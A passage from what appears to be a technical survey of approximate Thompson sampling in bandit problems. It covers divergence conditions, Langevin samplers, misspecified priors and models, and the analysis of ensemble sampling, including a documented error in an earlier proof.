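The bound with α₁ > 1 guarantees exploration, because Q_t must give some probability to everything that is reasonably likely under the posterior. Hölder's inequality shows how much. Let E be any set of parameters, such as those that make a draw optimistic. For α > 1,

Π(E) = ∫_E [π q^{−(1−1/α)}] · q^{1−1/α} dθ ≤ (∫ π^α q^{1−α} dθ)^{1/α} · Q(E)^{1−1/α}.

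By the definition of the α-divergence, the integral in parentheses equals 1 + α(α − 1)D_α(Π, Q), which is at most 1 + α(α − 1)ε. Solving for Q(E) gives

Q(E) ≥ [Π(E)^α / (1 + α(α − 1)ε)]^{1/(α−1)}.

If exact draws are optimistic with at least a constant probability, approximate draws are too, though the constant may be smaller. For the widened Gaussian draws used in the frequentist proofs, the probability is at least 0.159. With α = 2 and ε = 1, approximate draws are then optimistic with probability at least 0.159²/3, or about 0.0084. The average wait for an optimistic draw can therefore rise from about 6 rounds to about 119.

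The bound with α₂ < 0 limits how often draws from Q land in regions of low posterior probability. Swapping Π and Q in the inequality and setting α₂ = −1 and ε = 1 gives Q(E) ≤ √(3Π(E)). A region with a posterior probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most about 0.0017 under Q, so predictions based on the draws remain accurate.

The regret proof for linear Thompson sampling requires the agent's draws to be optimistic often enough and rarely far off. Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent that meets both requirements still has regret of order d^{3/2}√T, up to logarithmic factors, for any finite ε. The approximation affects only the constants, although these can become very large.

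### How the two bounds exclude the constructions

Each construction with linear regret violates one of the two bounds. For the over-exploring agent with KL(Π_t, Q_t) ≤ 0.1, the divergence at α₂ = −1 is about 4.5 when the posterior probability that arm 2 is best has fallen to 0.001, and about 4,500 when that probability is 0.000001, so the divergence eventually exceeds any ε. The construction with separate beliefs for each arm violates the same bound.

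The under-exploring agent violates the other bound because its divergence is infinite for every α₁ > 1. To satisfy the bound, the agent must give the better arm more than a token probability. For example, if the posterior gives the better arm a 10% chance of being the best, then with α₁ = 2 and ε = 1 the agent must choose it with probability at least 0.1²/3, or about once in 300 rounds. Those pulls start to correct the posterior, just as random actions would.

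### When a fixed error in width is acceptable

Gaussian approximations with the right mean but the wrong width show how the choice of α₁ and α₂ matters. In one dimension, let the posterior have variance v and the approximation variance s²v. Then

∫ π^α q^{1−α} dθ = s^α / √(αs² + 1 − α),

provided that the expression under the root is positive. Otherwise the integral is infinite. The variance v cancels out, and both divergences are finite exactly when

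1 − 1/α₁ < s² < 1 + 1/|α₂|.

With α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1, the condition allows a standard deviation between 0.71 and 1.41 times the correct one. Moving α₁ closer to 1 and α₂ closer to 0 widens this range without limit, so for any fixed s, some pair satisfies the condition. The narrow sampler with s = 0.3 requires α₁ below about 1.10, and the wide sampler with s = 4.5 requires α₂ between about −0.05 and 0.

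But values of α₁ close to 1 make the guarantee very weak. If exact draws are optimistic with probability 0.159, Hölder's inequality guarantees only that the narrow sampler's draws are optimistic with probability at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, even with the best choice of α₁. The actual probability is about 0.0004. So the theorem proves that regret is eventually sublinear, but its bound has no practical value for an error of this size.

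High dimensions weaken the guarantee further. If the widths are wrong by the same factor in all d directions, the integral is the one-dimensional integral raised to the power d. With α₁ = 2 and every width 10% too small, the guaranteed chance of optimism is about 0.024 in one dimension, 0.0015 in 100 dimensions and 10⁻¹⁴ in 1,000. The actual chance is about 0.13 in any dimension, and applying Hölder's inequality only to the direction of the best action would keep the guarantee from shrinking with d. The d^{3/2}√T rate holds for a fixed ε, but a small error in every coordinate can make ε grow exponentially with d.

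### The linear theorem starts from a widened posterior

In the 2024 theorem, Huang and colleagues take Π_t to be the widened distribution from the frequentist proofs, not the Bayesian posterior. The approximation has to be close to this widened distribution.

With Gaussian noise, the true posterior is σ/β_t times as wide as the widened one, and this ratio shrinks as β_t grows. For any fixed α₁ > 1, the square of the ratio eventually falls below 1 − 1/α₁. The first divergence is then infinite, so exact posterior sampling violates the condition. This is consistent with the examples Hamidi and Bayati constructed in which unwidened sampling fails. An inference method that approximates the Bayesian posterior well would have to scale up the spread of its draws by about β_t/σ for the theorem to apply.

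### Choosing by quantiles instead of draws

For K separate arms, the 2022 guarantee applies to the Bayesian upper confidence bound method, which is related to Thompson sampling. The agent computes a high quantile of its belief about each arm, rather than drawing at random, and picks the arm with the highest quantile. With exact beliefs, the standard choice in round t is roughly the quantile at level 1 − 1/t.

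If the approximation is too narrow, this quantile is too low. Huang and colleagues compensate by raising the level to 1 − 1/t^{α₁/(α₁−1)}. For α₁ = 2, the level is 1 − 1/t², so in round 100 the agent would use the 99.99% quantile instead of the 99% quantile. By the inequality above, the approximation's quantile at the raised level is at least as high as the exact belief's quantile at level 1 − c/t, where c depends only on ε and α₁.

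With rewards of 0 or 1, they proved that the regret of this method grows only like log T, the best possible order. For α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1, the leading constant in the bound is four times the one for exact inference, and ε affects only lower-order terms. A large ε could allow the approximation to swap the beliefs about two arms when the agent has little data. As the agent collects data on arms with different means, the exact beliefs about them separate, and a swap would push the divergence above any constant. This result is much stronger than Phan and colleagues' guarantee, which gives no rate and, as Huang and colleagues point out, depends more on the random actions than on Thompson sampling. But the new result does not cover Thompson sampling itself.

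Quantiles also help with linear rewards. The agent picks the action x for which a fixed quantile of xᵀθ̃_t is highest. With exact widened Gaussian beliefs, the 84.1% quantile is xᵀθ̂_t + β_t w_t(x), the upper end of the confidence interval for that action. The method is then the standard upper confidence bound algorithm, with regret of order d√T. This is lower than Thompson sampling's regret by a factor of √d, because a quantile concerns one direction at a time, while a random draw moves the parameter in all d directions at once. Huang and colleagues proved that the d√T rate still holds under a two-sided error if the quantile is high enough. In the example with α₁ = 2 and ε = 1, the quantile must be at least 99.2%.

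### What the experiments tested

For separate arms, Huang and colleagues used two arms with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and averaged over 10 runs. They replaced each exact belief with a mixture of that belief, weighted at 10% to 30%, and a wider or narrower distribution. The method with the raised quantile had lower regret than both the standard quantile method and Thompson sampling. These mixtures satisfy the two-sided condition, at least for α₂ between −1 and 0. Because each mixture keeps at least 10% of the exact belief, no plausible value loses more than 90% of its density. The wider component is not wide enough to make the other divergence infinite.

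The linear experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem. Huang and colleagues gave the agent 10 random contexts per round, in 5, 10 or 20 dimensions, over 500 or 1,000 rounds. To avoid inverting a full matrix, their approximation replaced V_t with its diagonal when computing both the mean and the covariance. Regret appeared sublinear and was similar to that of the exact algorithms. In separate timing tests with 500 to 2,000 dimensions, approximate Thompson sampling ran about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the exact version.

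They did not check whether this approximation satisfies the two-sided condition, and it probably doesn't. The agent favours contexts that point along its estimate of θ*, so the off-diagonal entries of V_t grow in proportion to t. Ignoring them leaves an error in the estimated mean that does not shrink, while the exact and approximate posteriors both keep narrowing, so the divergences between them grow without limit. In one of the test problems, the coordinates of θ* alternate between 1 and −1. By symmetry, the error there should stretch the estimate without changing its direction, so the agent still ranks the contexts correctly and can have low regret without a bounded inference error.

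The test problems may also have required little exploration. When Huang and colleagues varied the quantile in a 20-dimensional problem, the method did best at around 60% and well anywhere from 50% to 70%, although their theorem requires at least 84% even with exact inference. The 50% quantile of a Gaussian is its mean, so an agent using it is greedy. The new random contexts in each round probably gave the agent variety that it would otherwise have lacked.

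## Errors that fade with data and errors that do not

The two-sided condition covers errors that never shrink, provided they stay bounded in both directions. Some errors shrink as rewards come in, while others persist or grow. If an inference method stops too early, running it for longer can reduce the error. A wrong prior is a mistake made only at the start, and data can usually correct it. A wrong model of the rewards can add a constant amount of regret per round, even if the agent applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

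### Langevin sampling, step by step

Langevin sampling is a Markov chain method that needs only the gradient of the log-posterior, so the agent never has to normalise the density. For an arm with n observed rewards, let U(θ) be minus the log of the prior density times the likelihood. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It starts from θ, the chain's position at the end of the previous round.
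2. It computes the gradient ∇U(θ).
3. It moves to θ − h∇U(θ) + √(2h)ξ, where h is the step size and ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a total of N times and uses the final position as its draw.

The gradient pulls the chain towards the peak of the posterior, and the noise keeps it from settling there.

Suppose the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1, the prior is flat and the average reward so far is x̄. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean x̄ and standard deviation 1/√n, and the gradient is n(θ − x̄). With h = 0.2/n, one step gives

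θ_new = 0.8θ + 0.2x̄ + √(0.4/n)ξ.

Each step removes a fifth of the distance to x̄, so about a tenth of the initial distance is left after ten steps. The step size h has to shrink as n grows. If h were fixed at 0.002, for example, the chain would diverge once n passed 1,000, because it would overshoot x̄ by more with each step.

Starting the chain from its previous position, known as a warm start, saves a lot of computation. One new reward typically moves x̄ by about 1/n, far less than the posterior's width of 1/√n, so a few steps are enough to adjust. A chain restarted at a distance of 1 from x̄ would need about 21 steps to come within 1/√n of it when n = 10,000, and about 31 when n is a million.

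### How the error keeps pace with the posterior

Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, used a step size proportional to 1/n, a warm start and a constant number of steps per round. They assumed that the likelihood and the prior are log-concave, so neither has separate peaks. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound on this error shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as the width of the posterior.

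In the Gaussian example, the chain's variance is 1.11/n in the long run, while the posterior's is 1/n. The standard deviation of the draws is therefore about 5% too large, and the KL divergence stays at about 0.003 in either direction, however many rewards the agent has seen. The error shrinks in absolute terms only because the posterior itself narrows.

That is enough for logarithmic regret. If a worse arm has a gap of Δ, a draw has to be off by roughly Δ to mislead the agent. After n pulls, an error that large is on the order of √n·Δ standard deviations, so its probability falls exponentially in nΔ². Misleading draws are therefore very rare after on the order of (log T)/Δ² pulls. The agent also needs optimistic draws for the best arm, so Mazumdar and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the chain's output, whose variance also shrinks like 1/n.

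*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) studies an agent that deliberately departs from the posterior by raising the likelihood to a fixed power. With Gaussian rewards and a flat prior, a power of 1/4 doubles the standard deviation of the draws for any n, so this error fades in the same way.

An error that fades with data can still increase regret if it fades too slowly. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example with two arms whose true means are 1 and 0. After n pulls of the worse arm, the agent sets its sample for that arm to 2 with probability n^{−a}, and otherwise samples from the exact posterior. They show that regret is at least of order T^{1−a}, and conclude that logarithmic regret requires this error to fall at least as fast as 1/n.

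The example implies that even an error of order 1/n shrinks too slowly for logarithmic regret. Since n counts only the pulls of the worse arm, it stays small for a long time, and the error stays large. If the agent pulls that arm with probability about 1/n in each round, n grows like √(2T), or about 1,400 pulls in a million rounds. Logarithmic regret requires the probability of a draw that favors the worse arm to fall exponentially in n. The full-gradient Langevin sampler achieves this because its draws have thin tails as well as a small average error.

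### The cost of using old data

In the basic version, each gradient step uses every past reward from the arm. Mazumdar and colleagues state the same bounds for a version that needs less computation because it estimates the gradient from a random batch of past rewards whose size does not grow.

The Gaussian example casts doubt on that claim. With a batch of 20, each step moves the chain a fifth of the way towards the batch's average instead of x̄. The batch averages have a standard deviation of about 0.22, however many rewards the agent has stored. The chain therefore keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.07, while the posterior's falls to 0.01 after 10,000 pulls. For the fluctuations to shrink as fast as the posterior, the batch would have to grow in proportion to n, or the agent would have to take many more and much smaller steps. Short experiments may not reveal the problem.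 In simulations averaged over 100 runs, Mazumdar and colleagues found little difference between exact sampling and either version.

*Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* avoids the problem by using each reward only once, so the agent doesn't have to store old rewards. The agent keeps one estimate per arm and updates it with the gradient for the newest reward, plus a little noise. The weight on each update shrinks like 1/n. In the Gaussian example, this is close to keeping a running average, so the noise from single rewards averages out.

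Mazumdar and colleagues bound the distance between the sampler and a posterior that changes with every reward. The newer analysis instead bounds the distance between the estimate and the true parameter, without using the posterior. The mean square of this distance falls like 1/n. To choose an arm, the agent adds Gaussian noise wide enough to cover this error. Regret is then logarithmic for a fixed problem and at most of order √(KT log T) in the worst case, again for log-concave rewards.

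The experiments used up to 50 arms and 10,000 rounds. The modified algorithm averaged gradients over several recent rewards and began by pulling every arm several times. Its regret was often lower than that of the standard methods, but it grew almost linearly when the averaging window or the initial phase was very short, or when the algorithm added too little noise to its estimates.

### Error schedules in reinforcement learning

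In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the environment and so affects later rewards. In posterior sampling for this setting, the agent draws one complete model of the environment at the start of each episode, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy for all H steps.

Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, bounded the cost of drawing from an approximation instead. Let ε_l be the KL error in episode l, in whichever direction is smaller, and let mean rewards lie between −B and B. The extra regret in that episode is then at most a constant times

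H·B·√ε_l.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probabilities two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(ε_l/2). Two policies can differ by at most 2HB in expected reward over an episode. The shortfall of the draw, which averages to zero under exact sampling, therefore averages to at most 2HB·√(ε_l/2).

Over L episodes, a constant error ε and an error of 1/l lead to very different sums:

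Σ_{l=1}^{L} √ε = L√ε, and Σ_{l=1}^{L} 1/√l ≤ 2√L.

In units of HB times the constant, an error fixed at 0.01 adds up to 10 after 100 episodes, 1,000 after 10,000 and 100,000 after a million. With ε_l = 1/l, the totals are about 19, 199 and 2,000. Exact posterior sampling already has regret of order √L when H is fixed, so the 1/l schedule doesn't change the growth rate.

The schedule is sufficient but not necessary. In the Gaussian example, the Langevin sampler's KL error never falls below 0.003, so this bound would be linear, but the sampler's regret is logarithmic. The bound is loose here because it must also hold for errors as badly placed as those in the constructions of Phan and colleagues.

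Shrinking the error also takes increasing computation. In episode l, the algorithm of Jorge and colleagues sets a tolerance proportional to 1/l and runs a Langevin sampler until it meets that tolerance. Even under favourable conditions, their bound on the number of gradient evaluations per episode grows like l^{1.5}, so episode 10,000 could need a thousand times as many as episode 100.

Jorge and colleagues' theory covers posteriors that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that a Langevin chain can move between all the likely regions at a known speed. Such posteriors may have several peaks, so the condition is much weaker than log-concavity. The speed depends on a constant that should grow in proportion to the amount of data. They proved this growth for log-concave posteriors and some mixtures of them, but only conjectured it more generally. A general perturbation bound that they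 quote would let the constant shrink exponentially as data accumulate. The computation grows with the inverse square of the constant, so it could then grow exponentially too.

They also tested the method with a neural network on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, where it learned faster than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They note that the network's posterior may not satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality, so the theorem doesn't explain this result.

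### A wrong prior

An agent can also start from the wrong prior and then apply Bayes' rule exactly. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how much reward this costs over a short horizon of H rounds. Their example is a news website that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's prior, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

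2H²ε

less than with the right one.

The proof has three steps:

1. Both priors lead to posteriors through the same likelihood. Averaged over the data that the agent would see with the right prior, the distance between the two posteriors is at most 2ε in every round.
2. In each round, the two agents therefore choose differently with probability at most 2ε on average, so the chance that their histories differ at all is at most 2Hε.
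3. Once the histories differ, the loss is at most 1 per round, or H in total.

The bound is tight up to a constant factor. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2 when there are far more arms than rounds and ε is much smaller than 1/H. A loss of this size arises if each round has probability ε of a mistake that spoils all the remaining rounds.

The bound is uninformative for long horizons. With ε = 0.001, it limits the loss to 20 over 100 rounds, but after 500 rounds it exceeds the total reward available. Actual regret can grow much more slowly. Suppose that no set of environments is more than C times as likely under the true prior as under the agent's prior. Because regret is never negative, its average under the true prior is then at most C times its average under the agent's prior. The average under the agent's prior is the ordinary Bayesian regret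 of exact Thompson sampling, which Bubeck and Liu bound by 14√(KT). Regret under the true prior is therefore at most 14C√(KT), which is still sublinear in T.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 therefore leaves the posterior odds wrong by the same factor forever, but the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the data and eventually outweighs the error. Suppose two hypotheses' predictions for an arm differ by half a standard deviation of the noise. Each pull of that arm then adds 0.125 on average to the log-odds of the true hypothesis, so about 55 pulls offset the factor of 1,000. The over-exploring sampler of Phan and colleagues never recovers this way, because it moves probability back to the wrong arm after every update.

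The agent can recover from an error only if it keeps collecting relevant data and its prior gives the true environment some probability. If the prior rules out the true environment, no amount of data can correct the error.

### A wrong model

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classified what exact Thompson sampling does when none of its hypotheses is true. In the simplest case there are two arms and two candidate models, A and B. If the noise has variance 1, g_i is the true mean of arm i, and the models predict a_i and b_i, then one pull of arm i changes the log-odds of A against B by an average of

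e_i = ½[(g_i − b_i)² − (g_i − a_i)²].

This is positive if A's prediction for that arm is closer to the truth. The long-run behaviour depends on the signs of e_1 and e_2 and on which arm each model recommends.

| Case | What the data favour | Long-run belief | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (both models recommend the same arm) | The model that is closer on that arm | Settles on that model | Zero, or the full gap |
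| Self-confirming | On each arm, the model that recommends it | Settles on one model, partly by chance | Zero, or the full gap |
| Uniform dominance | The same model on both arms | Settles on that model | Zero if it recommends the better arm, otherwise the full gap |
| Self-defeating | On each arm, the model that recommends the other one | Never settles | A fixed share of the gap |

In a self-defeating case, model A predicts means of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and model B predicts the reverse. The true means are 0.4 and 0.2, so arm 1 is better. The formula gives e_1 = −0.1 and e_2 = 0.3. When the agent believes A, it pulls arm 1. The rewards average 0.4, which is closer to B's prediction of 0 than to A's prediction of 1, so the agent's belief moves towards B and it pulls arm 2 more often. Arm 2's rewards average 0.2, which is closer to A's prediction, so the belief moves back towards A.

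Dai and colleagues proved that in this regime the belief approaches a stable distribution instead of a single model. The average change in the log-odds must then be zero, so if q is the long-run share of pulls that go to arm 1, −0.1q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0 and q = 0.75. The agent pulls the worse arm a quarter of the time and loses an average of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per round. Its regret is about 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million, even though every update and draw is exact.

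The outcome is different if the same two models are used but the true means are 0.8 and 0.6. Pulling either arm then adds evidence for the model that favors that arm, so the agent eventually settles on one. If early luck leads it to arm 2, it loses 0.2 per round from then on. The forced exploration of the previous section would not fix this. With an exploration probability of 1/t, the agent makes only about seven random pulls of arm 1 in a million rounds, while the pulls of arm 2 keep adding evidence for the wrong model.

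Even a model that uniformly dominates another, meaning that it predicts every arm's mean reward more accurately, can still rank the arms incorrectly. Suppose model A predicts means of 3 and 0, model B predicts 0 and 0.1, and the true means are 1 and 0.1. Model B is closer to the truth on both arms, so the agent comes to believe it. But B ranks arm 2 first, and playing that arm gives regret of 0.9 per round.

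Dai and colleagues also apply the classification to a seller who chooses between a high and a low price but underestimates how strongly customers react to price. At the high price, sales can fall below what both demand models predict, which favours the pessimistic model and leads the seller to choose the low price. Sales can then exceed both predictions, which favours the optimistic model and leads the seller back to the high price. In that case, the seller keeps switching between the two prices forever.

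Permanent fluctuation among all candidate models is less likely when there are many of them. If the evidence pushes the belief in random, symmetric directions, the chance that these directions can balance is 2^{1−M} for M models, or about 0.2% for ten. Usually the belief concentrates on a few models or just one. Regret can still be linear, because the remaining models may recommend the wrong action.

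### Where common approximations belong

Variational inference refits its approximation to the posterior every round, and each refit introduces a new error. With separate arms and Gaussian rewards, the error of a mean-field Gaussian fades if the agent keeps pulling every arm, because the data gradually remove the correlations that came from the prior. Correlations persist among arms that the agent has hardly tried.

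With linear rewards, the error can grow. Suppose that d = 2, λ = 1 and the agent has played only the action (1, 1)/√2, for a total of 198 plays. Both diagonal entries of V_t are then 100, and both off-diagonal entries are 99. The agent has no data on the direction (1, −1)/√2, so the exact posterior still has a standard deviation of σ there. The mean-field Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1σ in that direction, and the gap widens each time the agent plays the same action again. This calculation is exact for Gaussian posteriors. It shows that the error is not guaranteed to fade, but not that the agent will always behave this way.

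It is harder to say whether the error from a finite ensemble fades with data. The models keep their earlier random perturbations, so the agent doesn't make a fresh error in every round. More data narrow the spread of the models but don't increase their number. Neither the Langevin analysis nor the bound for wrong priors covers this kind of error, so ensembles need a separate theory.

Neural networks are the least certain case, because they can combine all these errors. The prior over the weights is usually chosen for convenience, the inference is approximate, and the network may be unable to represent the true rewards. A larger network can reduce the last problem, but its posterior is still hard to sample. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that the shortfall of a model trained from a random starting point need not average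 to zero, so a regret proof has to bound it separately. The Langevin theorems don't fill this gap for networks in general, because they require either log-concavity or a log-Sobolev constant that nobody has shown to grow with the data.

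## How ensemble sampling works and why it was hard to analyse

Lu and Van Roy designed ensemble sampling in 2017 so that, for a fixed sequence of actions, every model in the ensemble is an exact draw from the posterior. In practice the actions depend on the ensemble, so this property fails. The proof of the first regret bound contained a related error, and a valid proof appeared only in 2022.

### The algorithm

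Before round 1, the agent draws m parameter vectors θ̃_1^1, …, θ̃_1^m independently from the prior, as starting points for the m models. In each round t, it then does the following:

1. It picks one of the m models uniformly at random.
2. It takes the action x_t that is best under that model.
3. It observes the reward r_t.
4. For every model j, it draws a noise term w_t^j from a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance σ² as the reward noise. It then updates model j as if the reward had been r_t + w_t^j.

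The agent uses every reward to update all m models, including those it didn't pick. It never redraws the noise terms, so each model keeps the effects of its own noise from all earlier rounds.

With linear rewards and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ in every direction, the updates give

θ̃_t^j = V_t⁻¹[λθ̃_1^j + Σ_{s<t} x_s(r_s + w_s^j)].

This is ridge regression on noisy copies of the rewards, with a penalty that pulls model j towards its own starting point instead of towards zero. Neural networks have no such formula, so the agent updates each model by gradient descent.

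### Why each model is an exact draw when the actions are fixed

Subtracting the ordinary ridge estimate θ̂_t leaves only the random part of the model:

θ̃_t^j − θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹[λθ̃_1^j + Σ_{s<t} x_s w_s^j].

If the actions do not depend on the noise, the bracket is Gaussian with mean zero. The starting point contributes a covariance of λ² × σ²/λ = λσ² in every direction, and the noise terms contribute σ²Σx_s x_sᵀ. These sum to σ²V_t. Multiplying by V_t⁻¹ on both sides gives σ²V_t⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. Given the rewards, the m models are therefore m independent draws from the posterior.

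We can check this by hand with one arm and two rewards. Suppose the arm's mean has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward noise has variance 1, and the rewards are 1.2 and 0.9. The posterior mean is then (1.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7 and the posterior variance is 1/3. The table tracks two models with invented starting points and noise.

| | Start | After reward 1.2 | After reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
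| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Model A (noise 0.9, then 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5 + 2.1)/2 = 0.8 | (2 × 0.8 + 1.4)/3 = 1.0 |
| Model B (noise −0.8, then −1.2) | 1.1 | (1.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.75 | (2 × 0.75 − 0.3)/3 = 0.4 |

After both rewards, a model equals 0.7 plus a third of the sum of its starting point and its two noise terms. These three numbers each have variance 1, so the model's variance around 0.7 is 3/9 = 1/3, which matches the exact posterior variance.

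Without the noise terms, the models would fit the same rewards from different starting points, and their variance after n rewards would be 1/(n + 1)² instead of 1/(n + 1). After 99 rewards, their standard deviation would be 0.01, while the posterior's is 0.1. The models' estimates would converge far too early, and the agent would stop exploring.

### What changes when the ensemble chooses the actions

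The calculation above assumes that the actions do not depend on the noise. In practice they do, because the noise in a model affects which action looks best, and that action determines which data all the models receive next.

Suppose an agent chooses between an untried arm with mean θ and a known arm that always gives a reward of 0. The prior for θ and the noise are as in the table, and the ensemble has only one model. If the model's initial value for θ is below 0, the agent takes the known arm, learns nothing about θ, and makes the same choice in every later round. Exact Thompson sampling would draw a new value for θ each round, so it would have a 50% chance of choosing the untried arm in each round until it first did so.

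If the model starts above 0, the agent pulls the untried arm. Suppose it does, and the reward is 0. The posterior mean is still 0, so an exact posterior draw would be positive with probability 50%. The model now equals half the sum of its starting point and its noise term. Since the agent pulled the arm, the starting point must have been positive, so the model averages 0.40 and is positive with probability 75%. The model is therefore no longer a posterior draw given the agent's history.

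A larger ensemble weakens this effect. With m models and the same reward of 0, the agent pulls the arm again with probability 0.5 + 0.25/m. But every later choice also depends on the stored noise, so the dependence can build up over time.

Because the agent never redraws the noise, it may also never try an arm. Suppose the prior instead gives the untried arm only a 10% chance of being better than the known one. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, all ten models in the ensemble start below 0, and the agent never tries the arm. The probability that exact Thompson sampling would go 100 rounds without trying it is only about 0.003%.

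Frequentist proofs for Thompson sampling need each draw to be optimistic with at least a constant probability, given the past. As Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) explain in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, this is relatively simple to show for methods that fit the past data and then add fresh noise. In ensemble sampling, once the past rewards and noise are given, only the choice of model is random. The probability of an optimistic draw is then the share of optimistic models, which can be zero. A proof has to show that this share stays above a positive constant throughout the run, even though the models influence the data they are fitted to.

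It is easier to show that no model is too far from θ̂_t. The agent draws each noise term after choosing the action, so this noise behaves like the noise in the real rewards, and the argument behind the confidence ellipsoid also applies to it.

### Redrawing the noise every round

Perturbed-history exploration avoids the dependence by redrawing all the noise in every round. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for linear rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent generates several "pseudo-rewards" for every past reward, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then fits one linear model to the real rewards and pseudo-rewards together and takes the best action under that model.

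The pseudo-rewards are fair coin flips, which have the largest variance of any variable between 0 and 1, so with at least one pseudo-reward per real reward, they vary the fit at least as much as the real noise does. Because they are drawn anew in every round, they are independent of the past actions, which let Kveton and colleagues bound the probability of an optimistic estimate one round at a time. They proved regret of order d√T for a finite set of arms, up to logarithmic factors that include the number of arms. Their proof uses on the order of d log T pseudo-rewards per real reward, which widens the draws much as the factor β_t does in linear Thompson sampling.

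If the agent redraws one pseudo-reward per real reward every round, it needs about 50 million random draws over 10,000 rounds, while an ensemble of 50 models needs 500,000. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives the total number of draws for redrawing as order T² over T rounds.

This growth is avoidable in simple cases, such as a fixed, finite set of arms with linear rewards, where the fit depends only on the sum of each arm's pseudo-rewards. Kveton and colleagues therefore draw each sum directly from a binomial distribution, so the computation per round doesn't depend on t. Neural networks generally have no such shortcut, so the agent would have to retrain the network on newly perturbed data in every round.

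### The 2017 bound and the error in its proof

Lu and Van Roy tried to show that ensemble sampling does almost as well as exact Thompson sampling. For K arms with linear rewards and any fixed θ*, they stated that

Regret(ensemble) ≤ Regret(Thompson sampling) + εΔT,

where Δ is the difference in mean reward between the best and the worst arm. The number of models has to be of order K/ε², up to logarithmic factors that include log T.

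The proof begins with the exact-draw property. For a fixed sequence of actions, the share of models that favour each arm is an average over m posterior draws, so it is probably close to the posterior probability that the arm is best. The chance that the KL divergence between these shares and the posterior probabilities exceeds a given size falls exponentially in m.

The ensemble's actions are not fixed in advance, so Lu and Van Roy made the bound hold for every possible sequence of actions at once. With K = 100 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, there are 10^20,000 sequences, far too many for a small ensemble to cover. They imagined that each arm has its own list of rewards and noise terms, drawn in advance, and that the nth pull of an arm uses the nth entry in its list. Then only the number of times the agent has pulled each arm matters, not the order of the pulls. That leaves at most about 10^400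 cases, and an ensemble of order K log T models is enough to cover them all.

This part of the proof is correct. The error is in the last step, which converts closeness in each round into a bound on total regret. In each round, Lu and Van Roy compared the ensemble with a hypothetical Thompson sampler that draws from the exact posterior given the ensemble's data and usually chooses the same arm. They then added up the hypothetical sampler's losses and treated the total as the regret of Thompson sampling. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), Qin, Wen and colleagues point out that these are different quantities, because a real Thompson sampler would have collected its own data. Lu and Van Roy co-wrote that paper and, according to Janz and colleagues, also confirmed the error in an updated version of the original.

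The wheat example shows that the error is serious. The farmer always plants variety 2 while her belief in it stays at 90%, a KL divergence of only 0.105. The faulty step relies only on this divergence being small, so it would apply to her too and limit her long-run loss to √(0.105/2), or about 23%, of the gap per harvest, plus the sublinear regret of Thompson sampling. She actually loses the whole gap every harvest. A Thompson sampler with her data would do little better, because it would choose variety 2 in 90% of seasons.

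Even with a correct proof, the 2017 bound would be weaker than it seems. Reducing the term εΔT to order √T requires ε to shrink like 1/√T, and the number of models then has to grow like KT.

### A valid bound that needs more models than rounds

Qin and colleagues proved the first rigorous regret bound for ensemble sampling. It covers K fixed arms with linear rewards, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, and it concerns Bayesian regret:

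Regret(T) ≤ ι√(dT·H(A*)) + ηT√(K log(6Tm)/m).

H(A*) is the entropy of the best arm under the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent initially is about which arm is best. It is at most log K. The factors ι and η depend on the prior and the noise. The first term is a known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second accounts for the extra regret from using a finite ensemble.

The proof never compares two agents with different data. In every round, it compares the ensemble's choice probabilities with the posterior computed from the ensemble's own data, and it splits the expected regret into two parts:

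- One part is at most a constant times √(d·I_t), where I_t is the information that the round provides about which arm is best. The agent can't gain more than H(A*) in total, so over T rounds this part adds up to at most the first term of the bound.
- The other part is at most η times a distance between the choice probabilities and the posterior. To bound this distance, Qin and colleagues reuse the valid part of the 2017 proof, which gives an average KL divergence of at most K log(6Tm)/m.

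This split works for any learning algorithm, so it is also useful for other approximations. If the distance stays constant, the bound is linear in T, so it does not contradict the constructions of Phan and colleagues.

The second term is of the same order as the first only if the number of models is of order KT/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With K = 100, d = 10 and T = 10,000, that means 100,000 models, ten times the number of rounds. Updating them all would take a billion noise draws, twenty times as many as redrawing one noise term for every past reward in each round, so the ensemble would no longer save computation.

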